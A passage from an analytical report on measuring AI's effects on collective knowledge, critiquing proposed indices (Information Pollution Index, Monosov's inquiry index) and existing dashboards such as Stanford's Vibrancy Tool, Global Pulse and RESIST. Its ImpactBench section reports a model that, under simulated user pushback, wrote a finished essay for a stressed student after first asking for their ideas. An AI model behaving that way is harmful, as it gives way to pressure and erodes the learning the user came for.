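The office's measure of reliable reading depends on people who grade news outlets, and they may change how they work without telling anyone. If they start asking a chatbot for its opinion, the grades could shift whenever the developer updates the model. The nearest evidence is about paid online workers in general. Guntuku found that half of the AI-assisted submissions involved fixed choices, such as ratings, which the platform's detector doesn't check. Clients nearly always paid for assisted work, even where they had prohibited AI. The office could include the same articles in every year's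 batch, so that a drift in their grades would reveal a change in the raters.

### Reading that moves into chatbots

Most data on what people read come from visits to websites, and AI answers reduce those visits. In the browsing data behind *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), only 1 percent of visits to a page with an AI Overview led to a click on a source the Overview cited. Users who didn't click may still have learned something from the Overview, but website visit data would not include it.

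In the Washington Post experiment, AI answers slightly reduced or greatly increased the measured reach of information on the most widely read topics, depending on whether reading an AI answer was counted. When Lee and colleagues counted only the articles people opened, this information reached 36.9 percent of readers without AI answers and 35.1 percent with them. When they also counted the AI answers, the second figure rose to 55.4 percent.

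Stack Overflow has a similar problem, because programmers may have moved their discussions to private chats. Kallel and El Louadi call this "measurement displacement" and say that no figure from a single platform can distinguish it from a real loss.

Leaving out chatbot reading could bias the statistical office's estimate of Q in either direction. Suppose a fifth of the country's news and reference reading in 2026 takes place in chatbots, and the office's figure of 58 percent covers only the rest. If 88 percent of the chatbot reading is reliable, the true share of reliable reading is 0.8 × 58 + 0.2 × 88 = 64 percent, and half of the 12-point fall since 2022 came from a break in measurement. If only 40 percent of it is reliable, the true share is 54.4 percent, and part of the decline is missing from the office's figure.

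Statisticians' usual adjustment for a new method would be a mistake here. They run it alongside the old one for a year and shift the earlier figures by the difference. But hardly anyone read the news in a chatbot in 2022, so both methods would have given about 70 percent that year. If the office added the 6-point difference between 58 and 64 to the 2022 figure, it would report a fall from 76 to 64 and bring back the error it was trying to remove.

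## Two proposed single scores for AI and knowledge

The invented statistical office had no theory for deciding how much a point of trust is worth. Two recent papers each start from a mathematical model instead and give a formula for a single score. One score measures the damage that cheap AI content does to the market for information, and the other measures how productively a population of people and AI agents asks questions.

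Most other recent proposals offer measures without combining them into a single score. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) proposes five measures of how well a community can still agree on what is real, such as the share of widely seen media with a verifiable origin and the time people take to settle whether something is authentic. *What and Whose Knowledge* (2025) measures the diversity of knowledge in language models' answers and compares it with that of traditional sources, but this covers only one part of collective knowledge.

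### The Information Pollution Index

*The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) models a market in which AI makes low-quality content much cheaper to produce and high-quality content only a little cheaper. A platform earns advertising revenue from both, and decides how widely to show each and how strictly to moderate. Consumers can pay to check what they read, but they check too little because part of the benefit goes to other people. Low-quality content therefore spreads further than is best for society.

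The index combines four dimensions of the resulting harm, each scored from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Nobody can observe these dimensions directly, so each has a proxy that an office could calculate from real data.

| Dimension | Definition in the model | Proxy | Weight in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution density | low-quality content's share of consumers' attention | its share of impressions (the times users are shown something) | 0.35 |
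| Welfare loss | how far welfare falls short of the best possible, as a share of the distance from best to worst | complaints per impression, weighted by the severity of the harm | 0.25 |
| Decay of trust | the share of the maximum stock of trust that is gone | how much faster users leave when they see a lot of low-quality content | 0.25 |
| Technology risk | how far AI generators are ahead of detectors | the relative drop in detectors' accuracy on the newest models | 0.15 |

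The score is a weighted sum, which allows full compensation:

IPI = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + w₃I₃ + w₄I₄

In the theory, each weight is the size of that dimension's effect on social welfare W, divided by the total for all four:

wⱼ = |∂W/∂Iⱼ| / (|∂W/∂I₁| + |∂W/∂I₂| + |∂W/∂I₃| + |∂W/∂I₄|)

This is the index's main strength, because the exchange rate between any two dimensions is the ratio of two harms.

However, the paper uses these weights only in the theory. The simulations use the fixed weights listed in the table, and for real data Zhang and Zhang recommend setting weights by combining theory, estimation and expert judgement. An office that built the index would again face most of the old arguments about weights.

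### Weights that move with the economy

The theoretical weights change whenever the economy does, so the score can change even if no dimension does. Suppose the four dimensions are 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4 two years in a row. With the weights from the simulations, the index is 0.570. If trust becomes more important and the weights change to 0.25, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.10, the index rises to 0.595, which a newspaper would report as more pollution. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that a policy can affect the index through its weights. They also say that anyone can clearly attribute a change in the index to its dimensions, but this is true only while the weights stay fixed. An office publishing the index could also report the change calculated with the previous year's weights.

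Permanently fixing the weights also causes problems. A later paper, *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), models the burden on consumers of searching through AI content as β ln(1 + ηD), where D is the volume of AI content, β is how much the noise bothers people, and η is a scaling constant. If η is 1, the first unit of AI content adds 0.69β to the burden and the tenth adds 0.10β, so no fixed weight fits both. As AI content expands, welfare rises steadily when β is low, but rises and then falls when β is higher. A formula that uses only the absolute size of each effect can't capture this reversal, because it would count an increase in AI content as harm even over the range where it raised welfare.

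### What the simulations found

Zhang and Zhang tested the index in a simulated economy. The paper lists 80 producers and 200 consumers for these tests, and 100 and 300 for a separate experiment on policies. The index had a correlation of −0.839 with social welfare. It rose by an average of 37.5 percent after four simulated shocks, and by 21.6 percent during a simulated fake-news event.

The correlation with welfare is less impressive than it looks, because welfare loss is one of the four ingredients. If the best and worst possible levels of welfare are fixed, welfare loss is simply welfare turned upside down, and the two have a correlation of exactly −1. Even if the other three dimensions were random noise, unrelated to welfare and to one another, the index would still correlate with welfare. With equal variances and the weights above, the size of that correlation would be

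0.25 / √(0.35² + 0.25² + 0.25² + 0.15²) = 0.48

Under six other sets of weights, the size of the correlation ranged from 0.486 to 0.710 (the paper prints these figures without a minus sign), and equal weights gave the strongest correlation. Zhang and Zhang call the result robust. Squaring these figures shows that the index accounted for 24 to 50 percent of the variation in welfare. Anyone who could measure welfare loss as the theory defines it would already know welfare and wouldn't need the other three dimensions.

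Two of the dimensions also overlap. In the model, pollution reduces the stock of trust, so a lasting rise in pollution raises the index both directly and through trust. If each 10-point rise in pollution eventually added 5 points to the decay of trust, pollution's effective weight would be 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.475.

A further simulation tested 20 combinations of AI's cost and how easily it replaces people in low-quality production. As AI got cheaper, pollution rose sharply (a correlation of −0.770 between cost and pollution), but welfare hardly fell (0.167 between cost and welfare). Zhang and Zhang read both correlations as support for their claim that progress in AI can harm welfare, but the second explains only about 3 percent of the variation. Pollution density was 0.954 at the lowest AI cost and 0.568 at the highest, a gap that would move the index by 0.135 on its own. The index could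 therefore worsen sharply while welfare barely changed.

### Policies that raise the score and lower trust

The policy experiment compared a baseline with five interventions, using an index on which lower scores are better. The simulation represents the tax only roughly, by raising the platform's share of revenue instead of taxing low-quality content. The subsidy lowers the maximum cost to a consumer of checking content.

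| Policy | Welfare | Pollution density | Trust | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.05 | 0.774 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| Tax | 78.68 | 0.663 | 0.323 | 0.654 |
| Subsidy for checking | 79.29 | 0.612 | 0.236 | 0.634 |
| Joint policy | 79.82 | 0.753 | 0.272 | 0.636 |
| Technology intervention | 79.34 | 0.596 | 0.277 | 0.622 |
| Efficiency boost | 78.97 | 0.657 | 0.321 | 0.651 |

Under the subsidy, the index improves from 0.694 to 0.634 even though trust falls by almost a quarter. With the listed weights, and with trust on a scale from 0 to 1, the fall in pollution lowers the index by 0.057 and the loss of trust raises it by 0.019. The other two dimensions must account for the remaining reduction of 0.022. Trust would need about 58 percent of the total weight before the index would worsen under the subsidy.

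The loss of trust may not be harmful. The model's equation for trust implies that less pollution should raise it, other things being equal, so something else lowered it. Perhaps consumers who check more find out how much of their reading is false. If so, they are right to be more sceptical, and the index wrongly counts their better judgement as harm. The three policies that lower trust are also the three with the highest welfare.

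The joint policy has the highest welfare but ranks only third on the index. This contradicts Zhang and Zhang's claim that a rise in the index always means lower welfare. A government choosing by the index would pick the technology intervention and give up some welfare. The index is also weak evidence for choosing between the five interventions, because their scores lie within 0.032 of one another and the index had an error of 0.045 with 20 percent noise in the measurements. Zhang and Zhang nevertheless propose a tax that rises and falls automatically with the index.

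Readers can find these problems because the paper publishes trust, pollution and welfare beside the total. An office that published only the total would have hidden the conflict. Readers can't rerun the simulations, though, because the paper gives only a placeholder address for its code.

### Measuring the four dimensions in real life

All the tests took place inside the simulation, so they don't show how well the proxies would work outside it. The proxy for trust compares users who saw a lot of low-quality content with similar users who saw little, and divides the difference in their rates of leaving by a baseline rate. If 8 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second leave, and the baseline is 5 percent, the proxy is (8 − 5)/5 = 0.6. Comparing similar groups is a strength because it separates the effect of low-quality content from other reasons for leaving.

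But users of a platform with no rival may distrust it just as much and stay. The proxy would then be 0, and an office would conclude that no trust had been lost. The model assumes that the platform has a monopoly, which is the setting where this proxy is least reliable.

Losing trust in a source can make people more likely to keep using it, even when they are free to leave. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 17,199 readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. Half took a quiz on telling AI-generated pictures from real ones, which most found hard, and the others took a quiz on where pictures had been taken. The AI quiz slightly lowered trust in every outlet the researchers asked about, including Süddeutsche Zeitung. Yet among the roughly 6,000 readers whose subscriptions the researchers could follow,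 the AI-quiz group had about a third fewer cancellations than the other group after five months. The researchers' explanation is that a reliable source becomes more valuable when everything else gets less reliable.

Based on the published averages, about 4.1 percent of the comparison group cancelled, compared with 2.9 percent of those who took the AI quiz. The formula then gives (2.9 − 4.1)/4.1 = −0.29, which counts as a gain in trust, although the survey recorded a loss. This shows that cancellations can fall while trust also falls, but it is not a direct test of the proxy, because the quiz reminded people about fakes without exposing them to more.

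Complaints are a poor measure of harm for a similar reason. People report a false story only if they notice that it is false, so if AI made such stories more convincing, complaints would fall and the index would improve. The proxy for technology risk measures the gap between detectors' accuracy on old and new material, so it would be 0 if they did equally badly on both. It also cannot get near 1. If detectors are right 95 percent of the time on the baseline data and do no better than chance on material from new models, it reaches only 1 − 50/95 = 0.47.

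Pollution density is the simplest of the four, and it rightly counts what people see instead of what exists. But someone still has to label the content as high or low quality. Zhang and Zhang base that distinction on the content's objective effect on consumers' decisions, which nobody observes for individual posts. The impression data also belongs to the platforms, which would have to agree to share it.

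The index counts low-quality content whether or not AI made it, so it can't separate AI's effect from other causes. It also has no term for the stock of knowledge, so a country could have very little pollution while heading for the collapse that Acemoglu and colleagues model.

### An index of how a population asks questions

The other proposal starts from inquiry, which the Information Pollution Index leaves out. *A framework for single and multi-agent human-AI curiosity ecosystems* (Monosov, 2026) models how people and AI agents choose which questions to pursue. Easy access to answers may train people to prefer quick questions or free time for hard ones, and the framework allows for both. Monosov summarizes a population's performance with three quantities.

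Volume, Q, is the total amount of inquiry, added up over all agents and questions. Topic spread, D, measures how evenly the inquiry is distributed over a list of topics. It is 0 when every question concerns one topic and 1 when all topics get equal attention. Frontier share, F, is the fraction of inquiry aimed at questions that would open many new gaps relative to what the group already knows. The index multiplies them:

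R = A × Q^a × (ε_D + D)^b × (ε_F + F)^c

A sets the units, the exponents a, b and c set how much each quantity counts, and the two ε's are small floors that stop the score from falling to zero when D or F does. Because the three terms are multiplied, a high value in one only partly makes up for a low value in another. Monosov gives no values for the exponents or the floors, does not test the index on data, and calls it a "toy framework".

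The floors matter most for the populations an office would worry about. In this invented comparison, community X asks three times as many questions as community Y and spreads them more widely (D = 0.8 against 0.5). None of X's questions are at the frontier, but a fifth of Y's are. All the exponents are 1, the two floors are equal, and Y's volume is set to 1.

| Size of both floors | Community X | Community Y |
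|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.101 |
| 0.01 | 0.024 | 0.107 |
| 0.05 | 0.128 | 0.138 |
| 0.10 | 0.270 | 0.180 |

Y's score less than doubles from the first row to the last, while X's grows more than a hundredfold. X overtakes Y once the floors exceed about 0.055. Choosing the floor therefore means deciding how much a community with no frontier inquiry is worth, even if the index's builder thinks of it as a technical detail.

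The paper's formula for small changes omits the floors, which matters for the same weak cases. If c = 1 and F doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, the score also doubles under that formula. With a floor of 0.05, the factor rises from 0.06 to 0.07, so the score rises by only 17 percent.

Volume has no upper limit, so enough of it can make up for low values of the other terms. With floors of 0.01, X would beat Y if it asked about 13 times as many questions. AI agents can ask questions at almost no cost. If they repeated every question in a community nine times, D and F would stay the same and the score would rise tenfold. The framework has a separate equation for the shared stock of knowledge, which counts each discovery once however many agents pursue it, but the performance index doesn't include that stock. The index also counts questions that people and agents pursue, whether or not they find an answer.

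Topic spread depends on how the index builder chooses the list of topics. Inquiry spread evenly over four topics scores 1 if the list has only those four, and 0.67 if it has eight. Frontier share is even harder to measure, because somebody would have to judge how many new questions each answer opens for the whole group.

The nearest available data are the difficulty ratings of Stack Overflow questions, where the share rated advanced grew about 3.6-fold. Advanced questions are not necessarily frontier questions, but treating them as such shows how much the index depends on the missing exponents. With topic spread unchanged, no floors and all exponents equal to 1, the index would improve unless the number of questions fell by more than 72 percent. If the exponent on frontier share were 0.5 instead, a 47 percent fall would cancel the gain.

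## AI dashboards and country indices now in use

The Information Pollution Index and Monosov's index of inquiry exist only as formulas and simulations. Other organisations already publish tools based on real surveys, documents and tests, and a statistical office could use one of these instead of building its own score. Two come from Stanford University, and the others come from the Collective Intelligence Project (a research organisation), the OECD, the Council of Europe (a human-rights organisation separate from the EU), Brown University, a researcher in Montreal, and a group that includes the MIT Media Lab.

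| Tool | What it measures | Source of the data | Combined into a score? | Sensitivity tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Pulse | people's views and use of AI | surveys every two months | no total | no total to test |
| Stanford AI Index, public opinion chapter | people's views of AI | Ipsos and other surveys | no total | no total to test |
| Stanford Global AI Vibrancy Tool | countries' AI activity | firms and research groups, such as LinkedIn and Epoch AI | weighted average | none, but users can change the weights |
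| OECD AI Index | how trustworthy countries' AI is | existing OECD indicators (planned) | planned | none yet |
| AI Pluralism Index | how AI producers govern themselves | their public documents and outside evaluations | equal weights on four pillars | described, without results |
| ImpactBench | how AI models behave | simulated conversations | grades for each model | none reported |
| Civic Information Index | civic health of US counties | 27 existing data sets | overall score | none reported |
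| Council of Europe's RESIST method | countries' resilience to disinformation | statistics, governments and civil society groups | scores for five policy areas, no total | none |

None of the eight dashboards and indices can show an effect of AI on a society, because none has a comparison group. Half of them cover AI industries, policies, companies or models rather than society.

### Trust in chatbots and the trust index

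The Collective Intelligence Project designed Global Pulse to track how far AI has spread, how much people trust it, and what they think of its overall impact. Jackson writes in *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators* that the questions about spread focus on higher-stakes uses. Respondents say, for example, whether their employers expect them to use AI and whether they turn to it for personal advice.

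They also ranked how much they trusted various people and institutions to act in their best interest. Chatbots came second, behind family doctors and ahead of faith leaders, civil servants and elected representatives. Chatbots' rank depends partly on which people and institutions are listed. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, public research institutions also rank above chatbots.

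An office that added this finding to a trust indicator could make the indicator rise or fall. Suppose it has surveyed trust in three institutions since 2022 and adds chatbots in 2026 (the figures are invented):

| Share of people who trust | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| family doctors (%) | 70 | 70 |
| civil servants (%) | 40 | 36 |
| elected representatives (%) | 30 | 26 |
| chatbots (%) | not asked | 60 |
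| Average without chatbots | 46.7 | 44.0 |
| Average with chatbots | 46.7 | 48.0 |
| Average with trust in chatbots reversed | 46.7 | 43.0 |

The indicator rises if it counts trust in chatbots and falls if it covers only the original institutions. It falls further if the office treats trust in chatbots as harmful, and Jackson gives a reason to do so. Doctors have a duty of care and elected representatives answer to voters, but chatbots have neither obligation. But a person who trusts an accurate chatbot more than an evasive minister may be right. The survey can't settle whether trust in chatbots is harmful, because it measures how much people trust them and not how often they deserve it.

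The choice of survey question will matter more as more people get news from chatbots. The University of Oxford reports that weekly use of chatbots for news has risen from 7 to 10 percent of people worldwide. A survey that asks only about trust in "the news" would record a loss of trust but miss any trust that had moved to chatbots.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, the latest compilation of results, covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. It reports that 58 percent trust chatbots more than their elected representatives. Jackson had reported an earlier round by giving the share who said no, which was 29 percent. If the two rounds are comparable, about 13 percent gave neither answer, so a journalist who inferred from Jackson's figure that 71 percent trust AI more would be overstating the result.

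These figures cover the world as a whole, not individual countries. According to the Collective Intelligence Project, a single round had about 1,000 participants from around 70 countries, an average of about 14 per country. With 14 respondents, a result of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 26 points. An office could borrow the questions, but it would need its own sample.

Jackson argues that no single statistic can tell whether AI is making things better or worse. Global Pulse asks people whether each technology is worth its risks, and no technology got strong support from more than 25 percent of them. Respondents weigh the benefits and harms themselves, so no official has to choose the weights. But people can weigh only what they notice, and Jackson points out that few social media users recognise the machine learning behind their feeds. Project Liberty's *Five AI paradoxes* (2026)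 also reports that most people count AI as part of their emotional support but want to hide how much they use it from friends and family. Respondents asked what they see around them would therefore underestimate how far AI has spread.

### Stanford's survey charts and its country ranking

The public opinion chapter of the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), is a dashboard. *Public Opinion* (Stanford HAI, 2026) shows how many people in more than 30 countries agree with statements about AI, and how the answers changed from 2024 to 2025. Ipsos, a polling company, has tracked many of these statements since 2022. The chapter also charts how many people trust AI not to discriminate alongside how many trust other people not to. This comparison is especially useful because a low figure for AI means something different where people trust each other even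 less.

The chapter also compares the American public with AI experts. Among the experts, 84 percent expect AI to have a positive impact on medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 44 percent of the public. For school education, the figures are 61 and 24 percent. If a panel of AI experts set the weights of an index, those weights would reflect a very different view of AI from that of the people the index describes.

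The same institute's Global AI Vibrancy Tool does produce a ranking. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) combines 42 indicators for 36 countries into eight pillars and then into one score, using min-max scaling from 0 to 100 and weighted averages. Four senior staff members each rated the importance of every pillar and indicator from 0 to 10, and the tool uses the median ratings. Research and development gets 28.6 percent of the total weight, the economy 22.9 percent and public opinion 5.7 percent.

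The four who set the tool's weights considered education and responsible AI relatively important, but gave them low weights because the data covered too few countries. The weights therefore reflect data availability as well as judgements about importance.

This index measures public opinion through social media. Fattorini and colleagues considered surveys, but pollsters don't repeat them every year and the questions change. They instead use three indicators: a country's share of online discussion about AI, its number of posts about AI, and how far positive posts outnumber negative ones. More favourable posts raise the score, so a country's score would fall if its people discovered a real harm and complained about it. The first two indicators probably measure the same thing. Dividing every country's number of posts by the same world total doesn't change its relative position between the lowest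 and highest countries, so if both indicators count the same posts, a single quantity makes up 61 percent of the pillar.

In the ranking for 2023, the United States scored 70.06, China 40.17 and the United Kingdom 27.21. The next seven countries were within about 9 points of the United Kingdom. This crowding is partly due to the scaling. American companies attracted $67.22 billion of private AI investment in 2023 and Chinese companies $7.76 billion. If the lowest country attracted almost none, China would score about 12 out of 100 on that indicator and the other 34 countries would score less.

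Among countries so close together, small changes in the weights can change the order, as Fattorini and colleagues acknowledge. Their published scores show how small. The pillar weights add up to 35, so if a user raises one pillar by a single step, a country overtakes the one above it when its lead on that pillar is more than 35 times the gap between their totals:

| Pair, 2023 | Gap in total score | Lead needed on the pillar (out of 100) |
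|---|---|---|
| France and the United Arab Emirates above it | 0.18 | 6.3 |
| India and the United Kingdom above it | 1.67 | 58 |
| China and the United States above it | 29.89 | impossible (over 1,000) |

France is strong in education, so raising that pillar's weight from 2 to 3 might lift it from sixth place to fifth. No such change would alter first place, but dividing the indicators by population does. Luxembourg then comes first with 46.84, Singapore moves from tenth to second, and the United States falls from first to third with 27.29.

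Adjustable weights let a sceptic quickly test an objection. They don't replace a published sensitivity test, because each user sees one alternative at a time and not the full range of results. They also let a press officer choose the weights that make their country look best.

Another weakness is that the tool replaces a country's missing figures with the median of all countries, so a country that does badly on an indicator would gain by not reporting its figure. For 2023, the tool had data on only 55 percent of the indicators for Russia.

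The ranking's past results have also changed. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) describes a release with data for 2024 and fewer indicators. According to a news agency report on that release, *India ranks 3rd in Stanford University Global AI Vibrancy tool* (Daily Excelsior, 2025), the United Kingdom rose from sixth place in 2023 to fifth in 2024, and India from seventh to third. But the earlier release had put the United Kingdom third and India fourth for 2023. A reader who compared the rankings as first published would conclude that the United Kingdom had dropped two places, while the revised series shows it gaining one.

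### Scoring governments and AI companies

The OECD's *AI Index* describes a planned "synthetic measurement framework" based on the organisation's ten principles for trustworthy AI. The index was meant to inform a 2024 review of those principles, but the OECD still presents it as under development, with no weights or scores.

The OECD's plan covers both computing power and AI's environmental impact, and a country that builds data centres will usually improve on the first and get worse on the second. A combined score would then mostly reflect how the index's designers had weighted the two. The OECD also wants governments to endorse the method, which would give the index authority but would mean that governments were approving the method used to score them.

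The AI Pluralism Index scores companies and other organisations that produce AI. In *Measuring What Matters*, Mushkani defines pluralism as the degree to which the people affected by AI can shape its goals, data, safeguards and use. The index gives credit only for documented practices, such as a public consultation with a published response, and does not measure how varied AI's answers are. Its four pillars (participation, inclusivity, transparency and accountability) have equal weights.

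For most indicators in Mushkani's index, the public record doesn't show what a company does. Mushkani therefore calculates each score in three ways: counting unknowns as 0, leaving them out, or counting them as 1. In the pilot, which leaves them out, OpenAI scored 0.32 with evidence on about 40 percent of the indicators, and Anthropic scored 0.20 with evidence on about 28 percent. If the evidence is spread evenly over the pillars, OpenAI would score 0.40 × 0.32 = 0.13 with unknowns counted as 0, and 0.13 + 0.60 = 0.73 with unknowns counted as 1.

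| | Unknowns count as 0 | Unknowns left out | Unknowns count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.78 |

OpenAI leads in two columns and Anthropic in the third, but both ranges are so wide that the pilot provides little evidence about which company is more pluralistic. Its more useful finding may be the gaps in the companies' published data. Filling those gaps with a median, as Stanford's tool does, would have hidden how little they publish.

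Mushkani recommends that buyers of AI use the lowest of the three scores and set a minimum for every pillar, so that good documentation can't make up for a lack of accountability. The paper also describes tests that drop pillars and vary the weights, but gives no results from them. The index scores counts, such as the number of languages a company supports, on a logarithmic scale relative to a high value among the companies in that version, so changing this reference value between versions could distort trends. A company with 20 languages gets 0.77 if the reference value is 50, but 0.66 if a later version resets it to 100.

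### Why a nutrition label for AI doesn't describe a society

The newsletter article *Reading the Label on AI* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports on ImpactBench, which the MIT Media Lab and three partners launched in October 2026. The researchers took 809 measures of behaviour from 26 existing benchmarks and tested ten AI models in 48,540 simulated conversations, or six per model for each measure. Another AI plays the user and pushes back to test whether good behaviour lasts. A one-page "AI Nutrition Label" summarizes each model's results.

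The models showed the desired behaviour in 69 percent of the tests for benefits and avoided the undesired behaviour in 53 percent of the tests for harm. Their worst area was learning and skills, where they passed 16.3 percent of the tests for harm. In one conversation, a model asked a stressed student for their own ideas, then wrote a finished essay for them a few turns later. In the knowledge-collapse model of Acemoglu and colleagues, this kind of help drives the decline in knowledge.

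The researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, so the 47 percent figure depends on how hard they tried and doesn't show how often AI harms people in real conversations. The users were also simulated, so nobody knows whether a real student would have handed in the essay, rewritten it or never asked for it.

The label also leaves out how much each model is used. Suppose model A passes 80 percent of the tests and model B passes 50 percent. If 90 percent of a country's conversations are with A and the rest are with B, the average pass rate weighted by conversations is 77 percent. If users switch until each model has half of the conversations, the average drops to 65 percent, although the models and their labels have not changed. Measuring the effect on a country's collective knowledge requires knowing how much people use each model and what they would have used instead.

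ImpactBench could still improve a study of AI's effects. Researchers usually record whether people had access to AI, without distinguishing between models. With scores for each model and data on which models people use, they could check whether people's skills declined more where the popular models did the work for them.

### Measuring communities and countries with and without a total

Brown University and the Listening Post Collective, a group that supports local media, publish an overall score for every county in the United States. Brown's announcement, *2026 Civic Information Index powers local assessments of civic health*, describes 27 data sets, including library visits, literacy, broadband access, voter turnout and medical debt. Newsrooms, funders and local governments use the scores to find neglected places, and one number per county suits that purpose.

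The county civic score covers much more than information. The 2026 edition adds environmental resilience, with data such as storm damage, so a hurricane could lower a county's score without closing a newspaper or a library. Because of this new pillar, overall scores from 2024 and 2026 are not comparable, as Brown University warns readers. The new edition updates 18 of the 21 original indicators, so the builders could have calculated a second score from those 18 for both years. The announcement mentions no indicator of AI.

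The Council of Europe deliberately gives no overall score in its RESIST project, which helps governments strengthen their countries against disinformation. The Council's *Strengthening societal resilience to disinformation in Europe* sets out three separate assessments of education, media, media literacy, youth participation and culture. Experts compile statistics on the country's circumstances, public authorities answer yes-or-no questions about their policies, and civil society groups answer similar questions about what happens in practice. Every answer is scored from 1 to 5.

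If the authorities' answers on media literacy earn a 5 and the civil society groups' answers earn a 3, the method reports a gap of 2, which suggests that the policies exist on paper but that few people notice them. An average would hide this gap behind a score of 4, which counts as "strong".

Without a total, a minister who asks whether the country is more resilient than two years ago gets fifteen answers. The method also keeps some of the problems of a composite index because it still averages within each area. For example, one indicator combines how much people value the media with how much disinformation they say they encounter. A country with the top score on the first and the bottom score on the second averages 3, the same as a country with middle scores on both.

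The five-point scale brings difficulties of its own:

- The statistics are z-scores, usually measured against the EU average. Each time the experts update that average, any change that all the countries share disappears from the scores.
- A z-score anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as 3, so a country can move by almost a full standard deviation without changing its score.
- Authorities that answer yes to four of five questions get a 5, which means "fully in place", with one measure still missing.
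- One question for civil society groups is whether they see a gap between media-literacy strategies and their impact on society. The scoring rule treats every yes as favourable, so groups that complained of a gap would raise the score.

The last of these looks like an oversight that the Council could easily correct, but a reader could not find it from the scores alone.

### Faults in common and missing measures

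Tools that don't produce a total score avoid most arguments about weights, but those that do tend to repeat the same faults. A few staff members set the weights for Stanford's tool, and the team behind the Global Index on Responsible AI also set its own weights, but only the Global Index publishes how far its ranks move under other choices. Stanford's tool and the Civic Information Index have each had at least two editions, and revisions make their headline results hard to compare between editions.

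Several of the tools also score favourable attitudes as good. Stanford's ranking gives higher scores for positive posts about AI. RESIST counts trust in cultural institutions and a high regard for the media as strengths, and the Media Literacy Index does the same for trust in other people. None of them includes a measure of trust discernment.

The largest gap is in measuring knowledge. RESIST includes the test scores of 15-year-olds and the Civic Information Index includes literacy, but no tool reports whether adults' beliefs about public questions are true. Stanford's ranking counts scientific papers and open software projects, which add to shared knowledge, but only those about AI. A country's score would rise if its programmers published more AI software, even if everyone else there stopped answering strangers' questions online.

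An office could fill part of this gap at modest cost by adding factual questions and Global Pulse's questions about chatbot use to a survey it already runs. It would then know whether people who rely on chatbots are better or worse informed, but it would need a comparison group to learn whether the chatbots were the cause.

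## Publishing the result and acting on it

The statistical office has three indicators that moved in different directions and an index that rises or falls depending on how the office builds it. It still has to decide what to publish, and a government may act on what it publishes.

### One score or a dashboard

A single score gets attention. Alkire writes in *Measures of Human Development* that institutions create international indices to interest policymakers, expose poor performance and encourage change. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* describes a "powerful motivational effect", especially for indicators that let people rank countries. A single score also makes governments easier to hold to account, because they can't just point to whichever indicator improved.

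The most recent large attempt to choose between the two forms comes from the United Nations, whose member states had asked for a limited set of indicators to complement gross domestic product (GDP). *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators, from healthy life expectancy to loneliness. The dashboard includes trust in other people and confidence in the civil service, but nothing on polarization or the quality of what people read.

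The group chose a dashboard, but it makes a good case for a composite index. Its members write that when one indicator improves and another gets worse, nobody can tell from a dashboard whether the country is better off overall. The statistical office faces the same problem. The group also counts GDP's narrowness as a strength, because it gives people one figure to compare across countries and years. And anyone who combines indicators has to choose weights, which makes the trade-offs explicit.

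The UN group proposed a dashboard partly because governments had asked for a set of indicators, and partly because a dashboard shows where a country is weak and what policy could address. The group also discussed headline scores at length but didn't agree on one. It noted that no method of combining indicators is generally accepted and that different assumptions can lead to markedly different results. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues, one of whom sat on the group, say it chose a dashboard because it is hard to combine unlike things without arbitrary weights or unrealistic offsets.

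The group does recommend developing a few headline scores later, and both of its examples start from household income. One adjusts income up or down for inequality. The other also reduces it when a country falls short of a benchmark in health, the environment or another dimension. To set those reductions, researchers need to know how much people value each dimension. They have estimates for life expectancy but not yet for some of the others. An index of collective knowledge lacks even a starting measure equivalent to income.

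Governments also disagree on how many headline numbers to have. The United Nations (2026) reports that some want none, some want a few and some want a single index. Talks resumed on 10 November 2026.

The strongest criticism of single scores comes from Ravallion's *Mashup Indices of Development* (2011). A "mashup index" is one whose builder can freely choose the indicators and weights, limited only by the available data. Ravallion argues that such an index can hide poor performance, and that combining indicators before people agree on the trade-offs can stifle debate about them. The paper quotes Marlier and Atkinson's warning that an index "may conceal the resolution of what is at heart a political problem".

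A total also gives little help in deciding what to do, as the similar technology scores of Finland and Japan showed. In Ravallion's example of poverty, some households need cash and others need services. A government that allocated help by a combined poverty score would send better services to some households that mainly needed cash.

Defenders of a single score can fairly reply that people who read a dashboard make the same trade-offs privately. Someone who looks at the office's three indicators and calls the change a decline has decided that 12 lost points of reliable reading outweigh 10 degrees less hostility and 6 points more trust. If that person values a degree of hostility and a point of trust equally, a point of reliable reading must be worth more than 16/12 = 1.33 times as much as either. The person may never have put a number on that weight, and nobody else can check it. The 2009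 commission led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi, which urged governments to measure well-being as well as production, approved of popular indices for making their weights explicit. But it also found, as Ravallion reports, that the value judgments those weights imply are often unclear.

The reply shows that a dashboard doesn't avoid value judgements, but not that an official body should make one judgement for everybody. Two readers of a dashboard can disagree about whether the country improved and both be right by their own values, while a published score puts the office's authority behind one of them. Many decisions, such as whether to fund local reporters, don't need an overall verdict. The reply does support publishing the exchange rates, which an office can do with or without a total.

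Both forms also need recent data. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP attributes part of GDP's influence to its quarterly publication, and says that several indicators on its own dashboard arrive two to four years late. With a four-year delay, figures published in 2026 would describe 2022, the year ChatGPT came out.

### Four ways to report the invented country

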